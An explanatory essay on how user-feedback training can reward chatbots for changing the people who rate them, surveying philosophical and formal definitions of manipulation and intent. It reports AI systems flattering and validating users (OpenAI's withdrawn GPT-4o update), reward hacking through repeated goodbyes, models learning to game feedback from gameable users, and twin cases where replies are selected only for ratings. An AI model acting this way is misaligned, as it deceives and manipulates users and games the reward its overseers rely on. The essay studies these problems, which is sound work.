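# Helpfulness or Manipulation: Defining Legitimate Influence on the People Who Rate an AI

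## How a rating is earned, and why help changes the person who rates

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which developers first train to predict text from vast collections of writing. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers then train the model with judgements of its replies. Paid annotators who follow written guidelines supply many of these judgements, and users now supply some with a thumbs-up or a heart under a reply.

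A good reply can calm a frightened user or correct a false belief, so the user's feelings or beliefs may have changed by the time they rate it. Training on these ratings favours replies that change people in whatever ways raise ratings. Some of these changes are the kind people hope for from a friend or a doctor, but others are manipulation, and researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish them.

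The rater, here usually the user, is the person who gives the feedback on replies that developers use in training. User-feedback training trains a model to produce replies that users rate well. Influence is any change, good or bad, that a reply makes to the rater's beliefs, feelings, preferences or behaviour. Manipulation is illegitimate influence, though people disagree about what makes influence illegitimate.

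### From a tap to a reward

Ratings enter training at a stage called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The developer gives the model prompts, scores its responses using various signals, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025, the company updated its GPT-4o model with several changes, including a new signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company suspected that the changes had caused this in combination, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs signal contributed.

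No user sits by to tap while a model trains. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, a second model that predicts the tap. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the whole path for Meta's chatbot, whose users can put a heart on a reply. They do so for about one message in a thousand. The team assembled a million examples, with hearts over-represented at one in ten, each holding up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label *y*: 1 for a heart, 0 for none. From these a model learned to estimate the probability *p* of a heart, by minimising the error

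−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when the prediction agrees with what the user did. During training the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update pulled the chatbot towards the winner.

Han and colleagues kept the weights on two objectives, helpfulness and safety, at 0.7 and 0.3, and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on a third, predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more. These gains are relative, so 28% raises the rate from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Helpfulness scores from a separate reward model fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

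Other developers rely less on user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's social characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found signals from live users noisy even after heavy filtering, used rankings by trained annotators as the main reward, and eventually used predicted thumbs-up only to help select training examples. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so changing the raters did not settle what a high rating is for.

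*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out another difference between users and annotators. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, but the user who rates it has just spent a conversation telling it about their fears and opinions. Training can therefore find whatever gets high ratings from that sort of person.

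### Two routes to a higher rating

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a news recommendation system can improve when its developer judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can get better at predicting, or it can make clicks easier to predict by changing its users or driving some away. Krueger and colleagues regard the second as a form of cheating in many cases, because the system changes the task instead of solving it. They note that any system trained on human feedback could do the same, since one way to satisfy people's preferences is to alter them.

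Notation from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets us state the two routes precisely. Let θ be everything in the rater's state of mind that affects the rating, such as beliefs, moods and wants. In simplified form, the rating of a reply *a* is *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*). A system can raise it by finding a better *a* for a rater whose θ stays the same, or by giving a reply that moves the rater to another state, θ′, in which *R*<sub>θ′</sub>(*a*) is higher. People rate a reply after reading it, so the rating always comes from θ′. The second route is therefore available whenever someone rates a reply, even to systems that aren't very capable.

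In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to keep to her diet. So the assistant soothes her, and Alice goes back to fast food and is sincerely content. The Alice who made the first request would have been horrified. We can't tell from the ratings whether the earlier or the later Alice should count.

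If developers closed the second route altogether, so that an AI could not earn ratings by changing the person who rates, they would lose a great deal of good help. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes of preference that come from good arguments or evidence, and they cite a collision alarm, which works by changing how drivers behave. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions software that orders a student's maths exercises, whose purpose is to change what the student believes. A chatbot that offers therapy is also meant to change its user. By contrast, when a user asks for help fixing a spreadsheet formula, the reply earns its thumbs-up because the formula works, and the user's state of mind has little to do with it.

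Meta's test hints that many conversations are more like therapy than help with a spreadsheet. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where the quality of a reply depends largely on its effect on the person's mood. The replies had also become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues counted hearts but did not measure mood, so their figures cannot show whether users felt better or just received replies in a tone that people like to reward.

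### Four cases and their twins

Four cases of help by the second route will test any definition of manipulation. Each has a twin in which the same person receives the same words and gives the same thumbs-up, and the two differ only in how the reply came about. In the original, the system produces the reply because it is true, apt, or good for this person. In the twin, training selected the reply only because replies of that kind raise ratings. Real systems will usually mix the two, but the pure cases make it possible to consider each separately.

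A patient waiting for a biopsy result cannot sleep. A chatbot tells her that most lumps like hers are benign, which is true. Her fear eases and she taps the thumbs-up. In the twin case, the chatbot tells her the same thing, but only because frightened people rewarded soothing replies during its training. It would have said something equally soothing if most such lumps were malignant.

The next case is encouragement. A writer is about to give up on a novel, and the chatbot tells him that the draft has promise. He feels encouraged and carries on. This case is hard to judge even without comparing it to its twin, because whether a draft has promise depends partly on whether its author keeps working on it, so encouraging him makes the reply more likely to be true. The twin system gives the same verdict on the same draft, but would have given it on any draft, because discouraged writers rate praise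 highly.

The third user believes that vaccines cause autism. The chatbot sets out the evidence that they do not, and she changes her mind and is grateful. Using evidence to correct a false belief is among the most legitimate kinds of influence. The twin system presents the same evidence in the same order, but only because users like her give good ratings after it persuades them. If the same training had used ratings from users who reward agreement, the system would have learned to agree with the myth.

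The last case is a widower who returns to the chatbot each night for comfort. It listens, asks about his wife, and leaves him less lonely. Unlike in the other three cases, the influence builds up over many conversations and ratings. In the twin, this form of comfort was selected because it earns a good rating night after night, and whether he is also recovering or seeing his friends played no part in the selection.

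An inspector who had only the transcripts could not tell a twin from its original. One could seriously argue that there is no difference to find, since the patient learns the same truth and sleeps equally well. Some definitions of manipulation imply this, while others imply that the twins are manipulative and the originals are not. Under either kind of definition, the verdict has to rest on something besides the words. Checking that the words are true is not enough either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes.

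The mathematics of reward can also fail to settle whether an influence is legitimate. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100, so his ratings add up to more than zero from the third step on. Most readers will find this influence objectionable, but a different story with the same numbers can make it look desirable.

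### Feedback gaming and sycophancy

Two existing terms come close to naming what is wrong with the twins. One is feedback gaming, which means raising ratings by exploiting a weakness in the rater or the rating process instead of giving a better reply. The phrase comes from Williams and colleagues, who call a user gameable if harmful means can get that user to give positive feedback. In their experiments with simulated users, models learned to game feedback. They list several reasons why ratings can be gamed. People like to have their views validated, they rate immediately although the damage may come later, and they do not see everything the chatbot did. A few rate in bad faith, to train harmful behaviour into the system.

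Meta's hearts are a mild case of gaming. Users tend to give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message with "bye" in it was twice as likely as the average message to get one. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the general term for raising a reward without doing what it was meant to measure. It exploits a habit of raters and can work without changing anyone's beliefs, so gaming can occur without anything that most people would call manipulation. The four cases are difficult because of the definition's own wording. It is far from obvious that a patient's relief at good news is a weakness, or that a reply isn't better for bringing relief.

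Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. In ordinary speech the word implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace it to servile or insincere flattery in pursuit of favour, which presupposes a human flatterer. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from their definitions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects the early ones. In 2021 Cotra still wrote of people who would do whatever makes you happy in the short term, while in 2022 Perez and colleagues meant only a model's tendency to repeat back a user's preferred answer. The now popular definition, from Sharma and colleagues, is a preference for answers that match the user's beliefs over true ones.

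Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not in itself a fault. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question; it treats praise as a separate behaviour. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy more broadly. On their test, a reply is sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift compromises what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or a needed correction unmade. Warmth and empathy alone do not qualify. Li and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items, so it is not yet clear how consistently people can apply it.

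The sycophancy test sorts the four original cases sensibly enough. The patient hears a truth and the widower receives ordinary sympathy, so neither reply is sycophantic. Whether the reply to the writer is sycophantic depends on the draft. The vaccine reply moves away from what the user believed, so it cannot be sycophantic. But the test applies only to the exchange, and each twin has the same exchange as its original, so it gets the same label. A system that changed people's minds purely for the ratings would pass, as long as it told them true things they did not already believe.

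A difference might lie on any of the four axes along which Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort existing notions of manipulation. Incentive concerns whether changing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training. Intent concerns whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Harm concerns whether the influence leaves the person worse off. A definition can use one axis or several. Susser and colleagues, whom they cite, combine intent with covertness, while Kenton and colleagues leave intent out and ask whether the person's response benefits the system. Incentive and intent concern the machine and its training, while covertness and harm concern the person. A twin differs from its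 original only on the machine's side.

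## Definitions by method: hidden influence, bypassed reason and pressure

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from two other kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, one person gives another reasons and leaves the choice to them. In coercion, the influencer forces the choice with a threat. A good deal of everyday influence is neither persuasion nor coercion, yet nobody objects to it, so manipulation can't be defined as everything else. For example, an applicant who dresses up for an interview hopes to make an impression, even though the clothes give the employer almost no evidence of what the applicant is like on an ordinary day. A definition by method therefore has to specify which means of influence are illegitimate.

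Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation under bypassed reason, trickery and pressure. Trickery depends largely on what the influencer is trying to do. Noggle treats hidden influence as a version of bypassed reason, but it deserves separate treatment because writers on technology have emphasized it so much.

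Researchers still use definitions by method to test AI systems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the goals are transparent and the evidence must hold up when the person examines it. A manipulator bypasses informed reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Such definitions appeal to testers because they can examine how a reply affects its reader without having to decide whether the chatbot wants anything.

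### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known definition of this kind in 2019, writing that "manipulation is hidden influence." In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they explain that influence is hidden when the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine, but framing is a more realistic one. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and the wording can influence them without their noticing.

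The view also explains what is wrong with manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone who does not notice an influence cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. They also argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not, so manipulation seems to require that she be unaware.

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. The argument classifies this as persuasion if she has assented, even though her father offered little except his own distress, and as coercion if she has not, even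 though nothing stopped her from getting on the plane. Requiring the assent to be meaningful only changes the classification from persuasion to coercion.

Nagging is even more obvious. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but still starts to wonder whether she should have children after all. A defender of the hidden-influence view can insist, without contradiction, that the people influenced in these cases gave in to bad reasons or weak will and were not manipulated. But the view then excludes some of the behaviour that people most often call manipulation.

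Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, the target's alertness determines whether it occurred. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. By this definition the salesman has not manipulated him, although he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. The definition also makes it tempting to deal with manipulation by educating the public instead of restraining manipulators. One could avoid this by defining manipulation as an attempt at hidden influence, but Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator has succeeded only if the target stays unaware.

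It is unclear what would have to be hidden for a chatbot's influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and how the influence came about. When a chatbot reassures the patient waiting for her biopsy result, the outcome is not hidden from her, since she wanted reassurance and knows that she got it. The mechanism is about as obscure as when a friend calms her down. But almost no user knows how a chatbot came to produce a particular reply, and even its designers do not fully understand it. If that were enough, nearly everything a chatbot does to anyone would be manipulation. Asking users whether they were aware of the influence would not settle the matter because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues note, people can be mistaken about how a system works, and being asked encourages them to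 say yes.

A narrower definition would count influence as hidden when the person is wrong about why the system produced its words. The patient assumes that the chatbot tells her most lumps are benign because it is true. She is right in the original case but wrong in the twin, where training selected the reply for its ratings. This definition separates the two cases, but it does so by the reason for the reply, so it is no longer a definition by method. A notice under the reply explaining how the company trains its model would also end the concealment, even though the words, her relief and the training would all stay the same.

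### Bypassed reason

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." If manipulation is defined as bypassing a person's reason, then on a strict reading deliberation must play no part in the resulting behaviour. That covers hypnosis and subliminal messages, at least as people imagine them, but hardly any ordinary manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a candidate who privately doubts that God exists and quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The trick works only because the voters can reason. They infer that he is like them, which gives them a reason to vote for him.

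On a loose reading, any influence that works through something other than understanding bypasses reason. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defined psychological manipulation this way. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, objects that asking someone out flirtatiously would then always be manipulative. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets frighten smokers and may tell them nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative either. Klenk adds that people often accept what others tell them because the source seems credible, without consciously deliberating, and that they could learn very little otherwise.

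Repairing the definition by allowing that feelings can be rational makes it circular. Fear is a sensible response to the prospect of lung cancer, so a warning that produces it might count as an appeal to reason. But if every appeal to emotion counts as an appeal to reason, so does the one Janice's father makes. We then have to specify which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and as Noggle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that is nearly what we wanted to use the notion of bypassed reason to decide.

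Two cases from Barnhill show how little the method itself helps to identify manipulation. In the first, Janice's father makes her feel guilty about a holiday until she cancels it. In the second, she has embezzled money from her employer, and he makes her feel guilty until she returns it. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, although the father works on the same emotion over a whole weekend and succeeds in both. The cases differ in whether Janice ought to feel guilty.

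Some philosophers define manipulation by damage to reasoning rather than by bypassing it. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulators use non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse." Gorin offers a counterexample to such views, in which a doctor frames a treatment so that a severely depressed patient can bring herself to do what she has already judged best. The framing effect compensates for a capacity that the depression has weakened, and her choice fits her own judgement better than it would have without the doctor's help. Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

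The legal scholar Cass Sunstein once called an act manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection. This leaves open how much engagement is sufficient. Renzo's and Gorin's proposals raise a similar question about which reasons count, since a person can have reasons as she sees them, reasons of self-interest and moral reasons, and these may conflict. Answering either question already requires a view of what good influence looks like. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein now doubts that a single definition will cover every case, and he offers two accounts without claiming that they are exhaustive.

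Philosophers have also not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influences that steer people towards better choices, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders of nudges point out that some food has to be at eye level, and that a surgeon has to mention either survival or death first. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. A chatbot also has to phrase its replies somehow, but by Noggle's argument that does not excuse training it to use whichever phrasing raters reward.

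### Pressure

Guilt trips and nagging fit best with accounts that define manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King described a physician who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it and could refuse without great difficulty, but refusing would be awkward and she wants to stay on good terms with him, so she takes it. Nothing is hidden from her and she has thought the matter through, but the physician has influenced her choice by making it unpleasant to refuse.

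A person can fall for a misleading argument without feeling any pressure, so most proponents of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure, as Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the widower's chatbot told him that it would be hurt if he went to bed, it would be applying pressure, as the physician did. But none of the replies in the four cases attaches an unpleasant consequence to any choice, so on this account neither they nor their twins are manipulative.

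### Either-or definitions

Subliminal messages and nagging have so little in common that some writers define manipulation with an "or". Joel Rudinow did so in 1978, when he defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, did the same for AI systems that communicate in language. On their definition a system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and the response results from any of these causes:

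- the communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

The system need not intend any of this. Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to the system, which can simply be a higher reward, to separate manipulation that the training objective encourages from mere error. In user-feedback training, this condition doesn't rule out any reply that gets a thumbs-up, because a thumbs-up raises the reward however the reply obtained it. All four cases and their four twins meet the condition, so the verdict depends entirely on the three causes.

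Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be "too wide-ranging". It covers a story that plays on the emotions, a joke that briefly creates a false belief, and the pictures on cigarette packets. They accept this breadth because, for safety, they would rather know about each such behaviour even when it benefits the person, and they leave open whether manipulation is always wrong. Such a broad definition is sensible for a screening test whose results somebody will review, but it is less useful for deciding which influence is illegitimate.

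Klenk objects that a definition of this form inherits the errors of its parts. If the hidden-influence criterion wrongly classifies harmless mental shortcuts as manipulation, so will any longer list that treats that criterion as sufficient by itself. A remedy for one part may also do nothing for another. For example, a disclaimer can expose hidden influence without reducing pressure. In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk adds that if the items on the list have nothing in common, we have no reason to expect them all to deserve the same moral response.

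A longer list would not let a machine find manipulation by reading transcripts either. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a friendly conversation, and Klenk doubts that anyone can tell which without knowing the motive or the history behind it.

Shlomo Cohen suggests that manipulation may have no definition. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, he reviews attempts to define it in terms of persuasion, deception and coercion. He concludes that influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. He also counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go smoothly, and sees nothing bad in it. His view fits the variety of the examples, but it means that calling an influence manipulative no longer implies that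 it is wrong. One still has to decide which manipulation is illegitimate, including whether comforting someone is.

### Comfort, encouragement and selected truths

Definitions by method give the least guidance about comfort and encouragement, which work through feeling. The widower's chatbot listens and asks about his wife. It offers him no evidence to assess, because he is not trying to decide anything. If every non-rational influence bypasses reason, comforting him is manipulation, and so is hugging someone at a funeral. If only influences like hypnosis bypass reason, comforting him is not manipulation, but neither is feeding his grief to keep him talking. On the reading in between, the answer depends on whether feeling less lonely is an appropriate response to his situation. People can reasonably disagree about that, because something attended to him and remembered his wife's name, but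 no person did. Examining the chatbot's technique more closely will not settle the disagreement.

He makes only one decision in the exchange, which is how to rate it. He taps the thumbs-up because he feels better, and that seems a good reason. So even if the comfort bypassed his reason, it is not clear that the rating did, and the system benefits from the rating.

The patient hears a fact, but it is late at night and she is too frightened to weigh it, so she takes it on trust. A definition that required deliberation would condemn the reply, even though most patients believe their doctors in the same way. If the reply is acceptable as testimony, that is because its source is reliable. The twin's source is unreliable, since it would have soothed her whatever the facts were. The two cases are again separated by something she cannot see in the reply. People disagree even about plain falsehoods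 when they are meant to comfort. Sunstein recalls that when his father had an untreatable brain tumour and about a year to live, his mother told his father that the tests had found nothing serious. He does not know whether she was wrong.

Another pair of invented cases from Barnhill is the closest comparison to the writer and his novel. Dick Cheney gets George W. Bush to approve a policy by flattering his image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. Karl Rove gets him to approve it by telling him that tough decisions will win him re-election. Barnhill calls only Cheney's approach manipulation. Telling the writer that real novelists never give up is like Cheney's flattery, while telling him that the dialogue in the second chapter works gives him something he can check. "The draft has promise" is somewhere between them. Finishing the book may be good for him, but that doesn't stop the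 flattery from being manipulation. Barnhill also counts it as manipulation when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. On Renzo's view, a writer who carries on only because the praise felt good might be doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

When a chatbot argues for a true belief by openly presenting its evidence to someone who can think about it, none of these accounts gives a reason to object. Its choice of evidence is harder to judge. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old patient who is adamant that she wants it. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of telling her that 90% do, and she declines. Similarly, a chatbot could persuade the woman who believes that vaccines cause autism that they don't by citing only sound studies and never mentioning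 vaccines' rare side effects. No reply can include everything, so leaving something out is not a fault in itself. Whether this omission is a fault depends on what she needed to know, and perhaps on why the chatbot left it out.

Gorin goes further and argues that a person can manipulate another using only good arguments. In Gorin's example, Jacques is convinced that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. This may be some other kind of wickedness carried out by honest means, rather than manipulation. But if Gorin is right, the twin that corrects the vaccine myth could be manipulative even if its reply included all the relevant evidence and every inference was sound,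 and nobody could detect this by examining how it persuades.

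## Definitions by intent: what the system is trying to do

James argued his cousin Jacques out of his faith by honest means, so if this was manipulation, it must be because of what James was trying to do. Many philosophers define manipulation by the influencer's aim. This approach looks promising for the four cases, because a twin differs from its original only in why the system produced the reply. But it requires us to work out whether a language model is trying to do anything and, if so, what.

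### Trickery

In 1996 Noggle pointed out that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters for the choice. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone's state of mind fall short of these norms. Claudia Mills described a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups such views as the trickery account, whose model manipulator is Shakespeare's Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs and groundless suspicion. The account also distinguishes Barnhill's two guilt trips, since guilt suits an embezzler but not someone who has booked a holiday. Charm and nagging fit less well, because the person may give in without acquiring any false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle's 2025 theory adds giving in against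 one's better judgement to the mistakes a manipulator can induce.

These philosophers disagree about how to judge whether a state of mind is faulty. Mills and Noggle, in their papers of the 1990s, judged it by what the influencer thinks, while Hanna judges it by the facts. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

Whether a definition judges influence by the influencer's view or by the facts matters when a chatbot gives false reassurance. Suppose it tells the patient that most lumps like hers are benign. The claim is false, but the model is sincere, at least in the sense that it would give the same answer to anyone who asked in any mood. Judged by the influencer's view, this is an honest mistake. Judged by the facts, the chatbot has given her a false belief and unfounded relief. Every confident error that changes someone's mind would then count as manipulation,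 unless the definition separately requires an aim to mislead. The verdicts are reversed when a system represents her lump as probably malignant, calls it benign to please her, and happens to be right.

Judging by the influencer's view is closer to ordinary speech, since nobody calls a doctor who misreads a scan a manipulator. But this only works if the influencer has a view. The twin would have said something soothing whatever the facts were, so it isn't offering her a belief it thinks is false. The belief is also true, and her relief suits the news, so the twin's reply doesn't count as manipulation under either reading of the trickery account. Her mistaken idea of why the chatbot is telling her this could count as the faulty state, but it may be that nobody intended her to have it.

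### Formal definitions of intent

Some computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to ascribe it to a machine without first deciding whether the machine has a mind. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from an agent that has beliefs about what causes what and assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. The definition has three stages:

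- The agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to have higher utility.
- It intended to affect some feature of the world if fixing that feature at the value the action would give it makes some alternative at least as good. Sometimes several features have to be fixed together, and then the set must contain none that is unnecessary.
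- It intended a particular outcome if it intended to affect that feature, thought the outcome possible, and expected no other possible outcome to be better.

A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung may know that the patient could die during the operation. She intends to operate and to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend the death.

Whether an effect counts as intended depends on which alternatives we consider. In one of Halpern's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If it was another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway. Likewise, a warm and accurate reply to the patient may be intended both to inform and to calm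 her if the alternative was silence, but only to calm her if it was a cold reply containing the same facts. Halpern concedes that people may disagree about the right model.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definition on criminal law instead. Under this definition, a system directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action could foreseeably cause the result, and aims at the result. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance and happens to hit still meant to kill.

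Carroll, Chan and colleagues paraphrase the last condition as a benefit to the system, but Ashton's condition is about aim. This difference matters a lot in user-feedback training, where every thumbs-up is a benefit. Ashton then loosens the condition for systems with no explicit aim, requiring only that the system had alternatives it foresaw as less likely to cause the result. Courts reason this way about someone who points a loaded gun at a head and fires. A chatbot can nearly always say something less soothing, so if it can foresee the effects of its words, then under this looser condition it directly intends the patient's relief in the original case as well as in the twin.

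The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person foresees as virtually certain without aiming at them. The standard example is someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton (2021) expects algorithms to do more harm through side effects than on purpose, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* proposes a way to add these effects to Halpern's definition. If the widower's chatbot comforted him for the ratings, it would obliquely intend his isolation if it foresaw that he would almost certainly stop seeing his friends, but not if it foresaw nothing. Ashton notes that some algorithms trained by reinforcement learning never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

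Carroll, Chan and colleagues use a looser test, under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning towards an objective. They want the test to identify systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people, since a system may have such an incentive but never act on it, for instance because it had too little training. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what it means to understand a system in this way.

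Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer something that one can try out. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway she would not bother. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed, so he did not intend to destroy it. In symbols, an agent that chose action *a* intended outcome *o* if, for some alternative *a*′,

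*E*[*U* | *a*] ≤ *E*[*U* | *a*′, with *o* guaranteed],

where *E*[*U*] is the utility that the agent expects.

Ward and colleagues refine this in two ways. First, people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. If Alice gives to charity to help others, to look generous and to save tax, guaranteeing one of these outcomes would not stop her giving, so they look for the smallest set of outcomes that would stop her if guaranteed. Second, they apply the test only in circumstances where the agent's choice made the difference. Without that limit, as under Halpern's definition, an app could count as intending its user to "watch" by falling asleep with a video running.

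### The test applied to the patient

Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 to the twin system and anything else is worth 0. The soothing reply gets a thumbs-up with probability 0.9 and a vaguer reply with probability 0.4, so the twin gives the soothing one. If the rating were fixed at whatever the soothing reply would have received, the vaguer reply would also be worth 0.9. The twin would then have no reason to prefer the soothing reply, so it intended the rating. If the soothing reply gets its rating only by calming her, fixing her relief would also remove that reason, so the twin intended her relief too, as a means to the rating.

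Suppose instead that the original system gets its utility from her having an accurate idea of her chances. Telling her that most such lumps are benign gives her an accurate idea with probability 0.9, while the vaguer reply does so with probability 0.4. Fixing the rating changes neither probability, so the system would still tell her that most such lumps are benign. It therefore did not intend the rating. It did not intend her relief either, because it would tell her the same thing if she were certain to be calm.

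The test separates these two systems, but an original system might also produce the reply because sleep would do her good. That system intends her relief, as a kind nurse would, so intending to change how someone feels is no sign of manipulation. The remaining objection to the twin is that it intends the rating, which is not obviously enough to condemn it. Few people would call it manipulation when a waiter smiles to get a tip.

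In one example of a manipulative recommender, the system can keep a user watching by showing either content the user likes or addictive content, and both strategies get the maximum score. Ward and colleagues show that the system intends the user to watch when it shows addictive content. By the same calculation, it also intends this when it shows content the user likes. The test identifies what a system aims at, but we still need some other way to decide whether it pursued that aim by legitimate means.

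### Looking for intent in a language model

The calculation for the twin assumed that we knew what it valued. We don't know what a real model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this version agrees with the original for a system that behaves optimally under every such guarantee and never switches strategy without a gain. They regard OpenAI's GPT-4 as arguably close enough to meeting these conditions to try the test on it.

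In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped.

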